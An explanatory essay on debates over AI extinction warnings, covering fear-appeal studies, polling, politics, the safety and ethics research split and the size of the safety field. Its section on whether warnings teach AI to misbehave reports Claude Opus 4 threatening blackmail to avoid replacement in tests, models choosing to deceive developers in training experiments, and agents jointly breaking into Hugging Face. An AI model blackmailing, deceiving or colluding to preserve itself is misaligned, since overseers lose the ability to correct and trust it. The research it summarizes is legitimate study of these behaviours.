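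People also disagree about whether talk of extinction is a distraction because they disagree about how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million will think the time should go to present harms such as fraud, while someone who puts it at 5% will think extinction deserves that time more than almost anything else. Counting articles or laws can show how much attention each issue received, but it can't settle which view is right.

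Some evidence, mostly from politics, supports the reverse charge, that talk of present harms distracts from extinction. The Paris summit of February 2025, a successor to Britain's, shifted its focus from severe risks to economic opportunity and a wider range of social concerns. Amodei called it a missed opportunity. Some people worried about extinction also believe that quarrels over bias made "AI safety" a partisan phrase in Washington, so officials stopped listening before they heard the argument about losing control of AI. This is plausible because Republicans often treated efforts against bias as censorship, but nobody has measured the effect.

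The clearest case is California, where Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could overlook smaller, specialized ones that might be just as dangerous. He also worried about the effect on the state's AI companies, which had lobbied hard against the bill, so it is unclear how much his concern about smaller models influenced the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models but places lighter requirements on the companies that build them.

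## What effects extinction warnings have

People who warn of extinction usually want somebody to act, and psychologists have studied for about seventy years whether frightening people achieves that. In their terms, a fear appeal is a message that describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. The usual theory is that fear moves people to act if they also believe that the recommended step would work and that they could carry it out, which psychologists call a sense of efficacy. Without that belief, they tend to deal with the fear instead of the danger, by denying the threat or giving up.

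### What research on fear predicts

Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behavior most when they came with a convincing remedy, and that people could also respond with avoidance or resentment. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 27,372 people, and its results were more favorable to frightening messages. On average, a fear appeal shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations toward what the message recommended, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile.

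Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they didn't. Frightening messages without a remedy therefore still persuade people, but about half as well. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, however, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Replacing "AI could cause a catastrophe" with "AI will kill everyone" may therefore make a message no more persuasive, and it gives critics an easier target.

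Messages were also about twice as effective when they recommended a single act, such as getting vaccinated, as when they recommended a lasting habit. This suggests that a campaign would work better if it asked people to write to a legislator once than if it asked them to stay alarmed for years.

Most of the experiments behind these findings measured the effect on the same day. About four in five of the samples concerned health, where people can often protect themselves, for example by getting a checkup. Individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from superintelligence. The 13 samples on environmental and social issues are a closer match, and their average effect was 0.24, with a margin of error that extended almost to zero. Extinction warnings about AI also tend to be weak on efficacy. The one-sentence statement of 2023 contained no specific request to readers, and an individual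 reader cannot bring about an international ban.

### A test that extinction messages lost

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared extinction warnings with other messages about AI in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly picked messages, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. Pollsters like this method because it forces people to choose, while a rating scale lets them call everything important.

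Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages only against each other, so a message can come last and still move people. Picking a message in a survey is also much easier than signing a petition or calling a legislator. Each theme had only three messages, so a single odd one, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme.

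The authors campaign on AI risk and believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious wish to see warnings about it lose. But the result does support the strategy they recommend, which is to mobilize people over jobs and children in the hope of creating demand for laws that also reduce the largest risks. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms might not expect campaigners to use those harms to draw attention to extinction risk. The plan could work, but a law that protects children from chatbots may do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control.

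Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions of the theory behind the idea about death and confirmed none. Messages that mentioned death did have a smaller average effect than those that didn't (0.16 against 0.34) when effects were measured on the same day, but the margins of error overlapped.

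The lack of a personal connection is a better explanation. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the statement on extinction and Britain's summit, then rose in late August 2025 when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. A personal connection may also explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did move the public. Its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many older viewers remembered bombed cities.

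### Why the September warning spread

Less than a year after that test, Coxon's post drew over 100 million views, though its argument was not new. Lichtenberg compares it with Jan Leike's May 2024 post resigning from OpenAI, which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about 1 million.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a process, called an availability cascade, that could produce such a difference. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so a claim seems more plausible when many people repeat it, and then still more people repeat it. Some join in because they don't want to look ignorant or callous. Their best-known example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State next to buried chemical waste. Kuran and Sunstein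 argued that public alarm there in the late 1970s grew well beyond the evidence of harm to health and helped bring about an expensive federal cleanup law.

A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and it can start almost by chance, for instance when a few large accounts happen to share a post early. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right or more credible than Leike.

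The rival explanation is that anger over jobs and data centers had already made the audience receptive. Lichtenberg cites polling that shows a majority turning against data centers in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. Gallup (2026) also found that the share of Americans who think AI itself does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and that more people expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

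The two explanations are compatible, since a cascade starts more easily among people who already distrust an industry. But someone who resents an electricity bill has no particular reason to share a post about superintelligence. Coxon also had advantages that Sharma lacked. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that July, and several of Anthropic's own safety researchers, including Hubinger, publicly backed his account. I suspect these advantages mattered at least as much as data centers, though nobody has tested this.

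### Polls before and after

Before the post, many Americans thought AI might end humanity, but this belief hardly affected their politics. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely ranked other issues higher.

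Poll results published after the post look far more dramatic. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) appeared on September 16. Two weeks later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The 27% in June and 73% in September shouldn't be read as a swing, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. Headlines also exaggerate the answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day as the 63% figure, describes about two-thirds of respondents as seeing a "moderate risk", which is milder than fear. Trippenbach and colleagues had already found in 2025 that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing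 control of AI.

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by asking a question the same way more than once. The Quinnipiac University Poll has a repeated question about AI, though not about extinction. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. So the post doesn't seem to have changed people's general view of AI much.

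An older survey series from Pew Research Center (2026) gives a similar impression of earlier warnings. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. ChatGPT became widely known and the first famous extinction warnings appeared between those two surveys, so it is unclear from the jump which of them worried people. The share then barely moved during three years of further warnings, and was 52% again in June 2026.

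Fear of extinction in particular has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov found in 2025 that concern among Americans as a whole was growing, so the rise began well before Coxon resigned. If the gap keeps widening, Republican politicians will have less reason to listen to the next warning, however good it is.

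Most people who worry do not want AI stopped for good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. The poll also found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they delay progress. Coxon's warning was mainly about AI itself, but more respondents worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

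### Bills, promises and the midterms

Politicians responded to Coxon far more quickly than to the researchers who had resigned before him. Within about two days, Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on developing out-of-control models. Common Dreams reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. Congress has not passed any of these proposals or those from Sanders, Casar and Lieu.

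The White House did more than Trump's first reaction suggested it would. On September 29, Trump and several AI companies signed an accord containing voluntary safety commitments. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Coxon's post may have sped this up. But in June, well before the post, Trump had signed an order seeking early government access to the most advanced models, and the July break-ins gave officials a separate reason to act.

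Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, but extinction warnings probably had little to do with it. In the poll Jain describes, taken about five months before the vote, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Coxon's post may have raised that figure, but the 2025 message test suggests that jobs and children were better themes than extinction for candidates who wanted to win votes on AI.

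The new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump could veto any AI bill it passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house, so the alarm politicians expressed in September may still have little effect.

The September warning seems to have gotten politicians to talk about superintelligence, which hardly any had done before, but there is much less reason to think it won votes.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

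Some critics say extinction warnings also incite violence. They argue that if people believe a few executives are about to kill everyone, someone will eventually try to stop those executives by force.

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate, and nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors said he had threatened to burn the building down and was carrying a document that warned of humanity's extinction and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. His lawyer said he had been in a mental-health crisis.

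If the prosecutors are right about the document, fear of extinction was at least part of the motive. We still don't know which warnings influenced him, or whether he might otherwise have turned violent over some other cause. A person can also have both a mental-health crisis and a sincere fear of AI.

Some in the technology industry quickly accused "doomers" of encouraging the attack. Altman at first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile published a few days earlier, though he later regretted his wording. He also wrote that anxiety about AI was justified and asked for calmer language. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, condemned the attack. It acknowledged that the suspect had posted in its public online chat but said he had no role in the organization.

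Critics of the movement often cite Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay, in which he said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, which is very different from a private attack. Still, a frightened reader could miss the distinction, and anyone writing about military force should expect that.

A single attack can't show how often warnings lead to violence. If The Argument's poll is accurate, more than 40 million American voters think extinction by AI is likely, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. The risk per listener is therefore tiny, but with an audience of 100 million, someone could still get hurt. That risk counts against warnings, as does the credibility lost through false alarms. It is a reason to avoid calling individual executives murderers and to give frightened people something lawful to do,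 but a weak reason to stay silent, since the same reasoning would rule out warnings about climate change or war.

Violence would also fail to achieve the attackers' own aims. Killing or frightening one executive would not stop the executive's company, let alone its rivals, and it would make officials less willing to meet anyone who shares the attackers' fears.

### Whether warnings teach AI to misbehave

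Another objection is that the warnings could help cause what they predict. Language models learn from text that includes novels, news and research papers about AI that deceives people or refuses to be shut down. A model trained on many such stories might learn to behave like the AI in them. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), drew attention to this possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*.

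In tests with invented scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model sometimes threatened to blackmail engineers who were going to replace it. Models from across the industry did similar things (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Many outlets treated this explanation as proven. Silicon Canals (2026) later corrected its own article, saying it had presented the researchers' preferred hypothesis as a proven cause.

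In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled experiment. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), changing only what the text said about AI. One version learned from ordinary text, and another from text with nearly everything about AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

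The researchers then gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being replaced. They had written the artificial documents to match only some of the scenarios, so that they could test whether any effect carried over to the rest.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
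|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Nearly all text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good behavior | 9% | 6% |

The stories of bad behavior had a small effect, and none on the held-back scenarios. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter removed about 9% of the training data, including general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent beings. Extinction warnings must have been a small part of that text, so the improvement can't be attributed to their absence. Stories of good behavior helped most by far.

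Companies train models further to be helpful and safe before releasing them. When Tice and colleagues did so, the version trained on extra stories of bad behavior made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because examples of bad behavior made it easier to learn what to avoid. The version trained on examples of good behavior still made the fewest. But these were small models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they only had to choose between two written answers, which is very different from working unsupervised for days as an agent.

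OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test on a more capable model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained copies on 230,000 of the documents about good or bad AI, then taught them to reason through math and coding problems. The copies still differed slightly on questions like those in the original experiment. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, and neither set of documents made a clear difference on average in tests where the model acted as an agent. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AI did better than the one trained on documents about good AI.

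OpenAI calls these results preliminary. Its researchers added the documents late in training and used only one collection of them, so earlier or more varied text might have a stronger effect. For now, there is little reason to ask people to stop discussing dangerous AI in case a model reads it. Developers choose what their models learn from, and they could add stories of good behavior instead. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding such stories lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

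## What balanced attention would mean

Critics of extinction warnings and the people who issue them both ask for more balanced attention to the dangers of AI. Balance can mean at least four things: equal time for each side, attention in proportion to expert opinion, attention in proportion to expected harm, or attention spread so that every serious risk gets some minimum. These meanings can lead to very different decisions.

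Suppose a newspaper editor has room this year for ten long articles on the dangers of AI and wants to be fair.

### Ten articles to fill

Equal time looks like the simplest form of balance, but it depends on how an editor defines the sides. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, quotes a classic definition that asks reporters to give the legitimate representatives of conflicting sides "roughly equal attention". An editor who takes the sides to be extinction and present harms might run five articles on each. But if the editor thinks the argument is between people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who find the idea absurd, those two groups get five articles each, and there are none on present harms such as biased hiring software.

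An editor who follows expert opinion would give existential risk more or less coverage depending on which survey question they relied on. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3.4% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. On that basis, the editor would run no articles about it, or one if they counted related fears. Grace and colleagues asked about probabilities instead, and between 38% and 51% of their respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The editor would then run four or five articles.

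Suppose the editor divides the ten articles by expected harm, and that an AI catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value while present harms are certain to destroy 1 unit over the same period. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, its expected harm is 5 units, and catastrophe gets about eight of the ten articles. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it gets about three. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, catastrophe gets all ten even when its probability is tiny, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

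An editor who sets a minimum amount of coverage for each serious risk starts by listing those risks. If the list has five entries (loss of control, fraud and misinformation, discrimination, lost jobs, and harm to vulnerable users) and there are ten articles to assign, each risk gets one article and the editor can assign the other five freely.

| Meaning of balance | Articles on extinction or loss of control | What the number depends on |
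|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 5 | Who counts as a side |
| Expert opinion | 0 to 5 | The question put to experts |
| Expected harm | 3 to 8 | The probability of catastrophe |
| A minimum for each risk | 1 to 6 | Which risks make the list |

An editor who runs a single article on extinction has given the subject plenty of space or badly neglected it, depending on the standard used.

A big advantage of a minimum is that people who disagree about the probability of extinction can still agree on it. A minimum matters more for a government institute with ten research teams than for a newspaper, because an editor who guessed wrong can commission different articles next month, but an institute that closes its only team on discrimination or loss of control may need years to rebuild it. The weakness is that everyone wants their own concern on the list, and ten teams can't cover twenty concerns. A minimum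 also doesn't show where an extra team would do the most good.

No institution has to meet the minimum by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, can leave bias to another public body if that body covers it.

### False balance

Giving both sides equal time does the most damage when nearly all the evidence is on one side. In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on whether climate change was real, although about 97% of the scientific community agreed that it was. The station invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to argue with Philip Foster, who denied climate change. Read refused to appear, and the station went ahead with another guest in his place.

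Terzian uses this broadcast to explain false balance, which means presenting the parties to a disagreement as comparably credible when they aren't. Most listeners can't judge climate science for themselves, so they rely on what the program implies. The invitation implies that Foster is worth hearing, and the debate implies that the evidence is divided. Both implications are false, but someone who trusts the BBC can reasonably believe them. Terzian therefore mainly blames the broadcaster, not listeners who failed to do their own research.

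In *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping* (2021), the philosophers Rietdijk and Archer collect evidence that false balance was common and that it misleads people. A 2013 count by the group Media Matters found that doubters made up 3% of climate scientists but 18% of the people major American newspapers interviewed about climate change. In an experiment on the supposed link between vaccines and autism, people who read a balanced article were less sure than other readers that no link exists. Another experiment found that two conflicting expert opinions weakened people's belief in a scientific consensus, even after the researchers had told them how strong the consensus was.

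Rietdijk and Archer also count it as false balance when a journalist answers scientific evidence with something irrelevant, such as a cold winter in response to a report on global warming. A journalist would do the same with AI if they reported evidence that models deceive their testers and then countered it with a poll showing that people like their chatbots.

False balance is much harder to identify in the debate about AI and extinction, because doing so requires knowing how the evidence is divided, and the experts themselves disagree. The researchers' median of 5% isn't a consensus that AI will kill everyone or that it won't. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, disagree sharply about the danger. A program that gave each of them half an hour would not create false balance as the one in Cambridgeshire did.

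Terzian's example of an unsigned painting fits this situation better. Someone finds the painting in a late grandmother's belongings and takes it to two art historians, who disagree about whether it is by a famous artist. With no reason to trust one over the other, the owner should suspend judgment. A newspaper that reports such a disagreement misleads its readers only if it leaves out something important, for instance that one historian used a method nearly all other art historians reject.

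The philosopher Mikkel Gerken describes a conflict between science journalism's aims of reporting opposing views and reporting the most reliable testimony. An editor covering climate change can resolve the conflict by trusting climate scientists, but it is unclear whether specialists or superforecasters give the most reliable testimony about AI.

Even a debate between two well-matched experts can mislead if the question is badly chosen. "Will AI kill everyone?" invites a yes or a no, and a listener who hears one of each may decide that nobody knows, so there is nothing to do yet. That is a poor response to a disputed danger, because even an unlikely catastrophe can justify precautions. Schipani, in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science*, points out that journalists who cover unsettled science face what philosophers call inductive risk. They may be wrong whatever they write, so they have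 to consider which mistake would be worse. An editor could avoid part of the problem by asking the guests how likely they think a catastrophe is and what evidence would change their minds.

People can also defer too much to experts. Rietdijk and Archer suggest that presenting a question of values as one for experts alone may be a "false imbalance". How much extinction risk to accept in return for earlier medical treatments is partly a question of values. AI researchers can help estimate the risk, but they have no special authority over how much of it other people should bear.

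### Two camps of researchers

Newspapers can rebalance their coverage quickly, but research takes years, so the division of attention among researchers has longer-lasting effects. Two large studies of the literature have tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. Almost equal numbers of these contained only safety terms (2,874) and only ethics terms (2,959), while just 609 contained both.

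By the standard of equal time, then, the two fields look perfectly balanced, partly because two of the twelve conferences Roytburg and Miller chose specialize in ethics and supplied about a fifth of the papers. Their "safety" category also covers much more than extinction. A paper on stopping a chatbot from producing insults could count as safety research, so the totals don't show how many researchers work on keeping control of a superintelligence.

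The main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were between members of the same camp. If two camps of equal size mixed freely, the figure would be about 50%, so there is a real divide.

Roytburg and Miller describe the collaborations behind the 83.1% figure as being between people who focus exclusively on safety or on ethics, but half of the 4,564 authors had mixed records. Under their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never write a paper together, because the paper would make at least one of them mixed. Their percentages are consistent only if they assigned the mixed authors to one side or the other. So the 83.1% describes people who lean toward one field, many of whom have also done some work that touches the other.

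Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the camps depend on very few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. (Their summary attributes a figure of over 85% to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore reflects a general pattern in co-authorship, since a few prolific people connect everyone in most sciences. Ethics researchers were even slightly harder to reach from one another than from safety researchers, as chains of at most five steps connected 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps.

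Co-authorship data also miss a lot of the exchange between safety and ethics researchers. A safety researcher may read ethics papers every week without ever writing one with an ethicist. Roytburg and Miller also left out journals and preprints (papers posted online before peer review), and a good deal of safety research appears only as preprints or blog posts.

### Ignoring, coexisting, bridging and attacking

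Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They gathered 1,775 ethics papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. One measured how seriously the paper engaged with the other field's positions, and the other how far it combined the two fields' concerns. High or low scores on the two scales give four modes:

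| Mode | Engages with the other field | Combines the concerns | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | No | Yes | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The two fields ignore each other less than the 95.4% of papers in the first row might suggest. Many of those papers mention the other field in passing. They make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone writing about racial bias in loan decisions may have had no reason to bring up superintelligence.

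The scoring has weaknesses too. The two researchers checked 272 papers, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the language model's. Agreement rose after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final figure is not an independent check. They also looked at only 100 papers from the disengaged group. If the model had missed bridging in 2% of that group, there would be about 67 more bridging papers, more than double the reported number, though bridging would still be rare.

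Open hostility is rarer still, with only 32 attacks on the other field in over 3,500 papers. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to make one, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. Anyone who knows the two fields from their quarrels on social media will therefore overestimate how much they fight, though the study leaves out social media and forums, where much of the fighting happens.

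Researchers seem less divided when asked directly. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety, ethics or governance and interviewed 17. Respondents rated biased decisions and human extinction as the two riskiest of four possible harms. Seventy-seven said they worked in more than one research area, though technical researchers collaborated outside their own discipline the least. Most of those invited had attended a conference meant to bring the fields together, so the sample leans towards people already inclined to cooperate.

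### What the fields could do together

The best argument for more joint work is that ethics and safety researchers often face the same problems. Both want to know why a model produces a given answer. Ethics researchers usually want an explanation a rejected loan applicant can use, while safety researchers study the model's internal workings to monitor and control it. Both also worry about weak regulation and about companies that check their own products.

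Ethics and safety researchers also both complain that tests often don't measure what they are supposed to. Ethics researchers point to benchmarks that never define the quality they are meant to measure. On the safety side, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a warning by Levinstein and Herrmann about tools for detecting whether a model takes a sentence to be true. Such a tool may instead be detecting something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains "not". A regulator who relied on either kind of test could approve a bad system. The two groups could save each other time by working out together what a test can prove.

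Joint work is most valuable where protection against one harm causes another. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased language models against marginalized groups. A safety team that never talks to ethics researchers could easily adopt such a method and count it as a success. Yet none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with technical robustness (how well a system withstands attacks and unexpected inputs), compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. The fields mostly engage with each other on broader questions, such as whose values a system should follow.

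Some dangers seem to get too little attention from either field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that engaged with both sides and discussed how multiple AI systems might fail or conspire together, even if each was safe on its own. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI's agents worked together, makes this gap look more serious.

Roytburg and Miller propose conferences with reviewers from both fields, and research that combines the fields' methods. For instance, ethicists' experience of consulting affected people could help safety researchers decide which "human values" to aim for. They also want tests that require a model to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Such a test would be useful if it reported the two results separately, since a model with an excellent average could still be badly unfair. Johnson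 (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, criticizes evaluations that collapse several values into one number.

### When present harms add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a more ambitious reason to connect the fields. Kasirzadeh thinks that sharply separating their concerns overlooks one way the world could go wrong. Hinton made such a separation in 2023, when he told CNN that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not think were "existentially serious".

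Most writing about existential risk describes what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, in which, for example, a superintelligence seizes control and people never get it back. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken the economy, politics and public trust. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

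She borrows the mechanism from the study of complex systems. A disturbance starts in one place and spreads through whatever is connected to it. Feedback then strengthens it, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, until the whole system passes a tipping point. In her scenario, set in 2040, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

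If Kasirzadeh is right, work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and the editor should divide the ten articles differently. Suppose that present harms destroy 1 unit of value directly and also add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy 100 units. Their expected harm rises from 1 unit to 2, compared with 5 for a decisive catastrophe, so they should get about three articles instead of two. If they add five percentage points, their expected harm is 6 units, and they should get slightly more than half the articles.

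Nobody knows whether the right number is five points, one, or nearly zero. Kasirzadeh offers no estimate and leaves open where the tipping points are. The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, is the least convincing. Europe recovered from the Black Death, and Germany and Japan rebuilt within decades of 1945, so anyone who calls this an existential risk has to explain why people could not rebuild again. One plausible answer is that AI surveillance might let a bad government stay in power indefinitely, but that is a narrower danger than the scenario's full list of harms.

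The argument also supports AI ethics less than it first appears to. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk could become existential. Software that unfairly rejects women for jobs does serious harm, but it would not make civilization collapse. A foundation that paid for ethics research only to prevent such a collapse would have little reason to investigate that software, even though the rejected women have a good claim to help.

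### Reasons to stay apart

Some disagreements between the fields are about values, and more meetings won't resolve them. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, lets anyone run and alter the model. People worried about misuse often prefer to keep the weights of a dangerous model secret. People worried about inequality reply that secrecy leaves a few companies in control of the technology. Releasing models in stages may satisfy both groups for a while, but somebody still has to decide whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater danger.

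Johnson thinks the two camps also disagree about what counts as knowledge. Safety researchers tend to judge a system by what it does in a test, while ethics researchers tend to study it within the society that built it and uses it. Each camp may find the other's evidence irrelevant. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said the fields should respect each other's perspectives but shouldn't be expected to "flatten their differences completely".

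Money makes cooperation harder, because the fields rely on different funders and may not meet as equals. Another interviewee said of the joint conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". The researcher who warned against flattening differences thought the conference's attempts to connect the fields had not worked that year. These are individual impressions, but the worry is reasonable. If a safety funder pays for a joint project, the ethics researchers may adjust their questions to suit the funder. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favor bridging, accept that it could sometimes weaken rules on AI and that confrontation can usefully expose bad assumptions.

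Separate fields are also less likely to make the same mistake. Suppose two teams examine a model and each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If they have trained together and share the same blind spots, it could be as high as 30%. Closer cooperation might improve each team's work enough to make up for this, but people who want to unify the fields should take the loss of independence into account.

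Most of the 3,373 disengaged papers are therefore probably no cause for concern. Adding a paragraph on superintelligence to a paper on fair lending would not make anybody safer. The gaps are in subjects that neither field fully covers, such as filters that protect one group at another's expense, or many AI systems failing together. An institute with ten research teams could assign one to these problems and let the other nine continue their current work.

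## How small the AI safety research community is

AI safety and AI ethics are both small parts of AI research, but nobody keeps an official count of either. People who call AI safety neglected mostly rely on a tally that Stephen McAleese compiled from public web pages. It is the most detailed count available, though the true number could easily be twice as high.

### The usual count

McAleese's first estimate of the field's size, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), was about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), 300 of them technical. Two people who each work half-time on safety count as one FTE. Technical work is research on AI systems themselves, and the rest is mostly policy, governance and advocacy. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) raised the estimate published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit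 that gives career advice, from 300 to 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000.

McAleese repeated the exercise in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and found about 1,100 FTEs, 600 technical and 500 non-technical. He listed every organization he could find, 70 technical (67 still active) and 49 non-technical. He estimated each one's headcount from its team page, LinkedIn and recent research, and calls the result "an intuitive guess". More than half of the technical organizations have five people or fewer. Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest with 50, ahead of Anthropic with 40.

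He also fitted a curve to the years since 2010, which gives 21% annual growth in technical FTEs. That is probably too low, because he assumed that every organization had always been its present size, which inflates the early totals. For instance, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. His totals of 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year.

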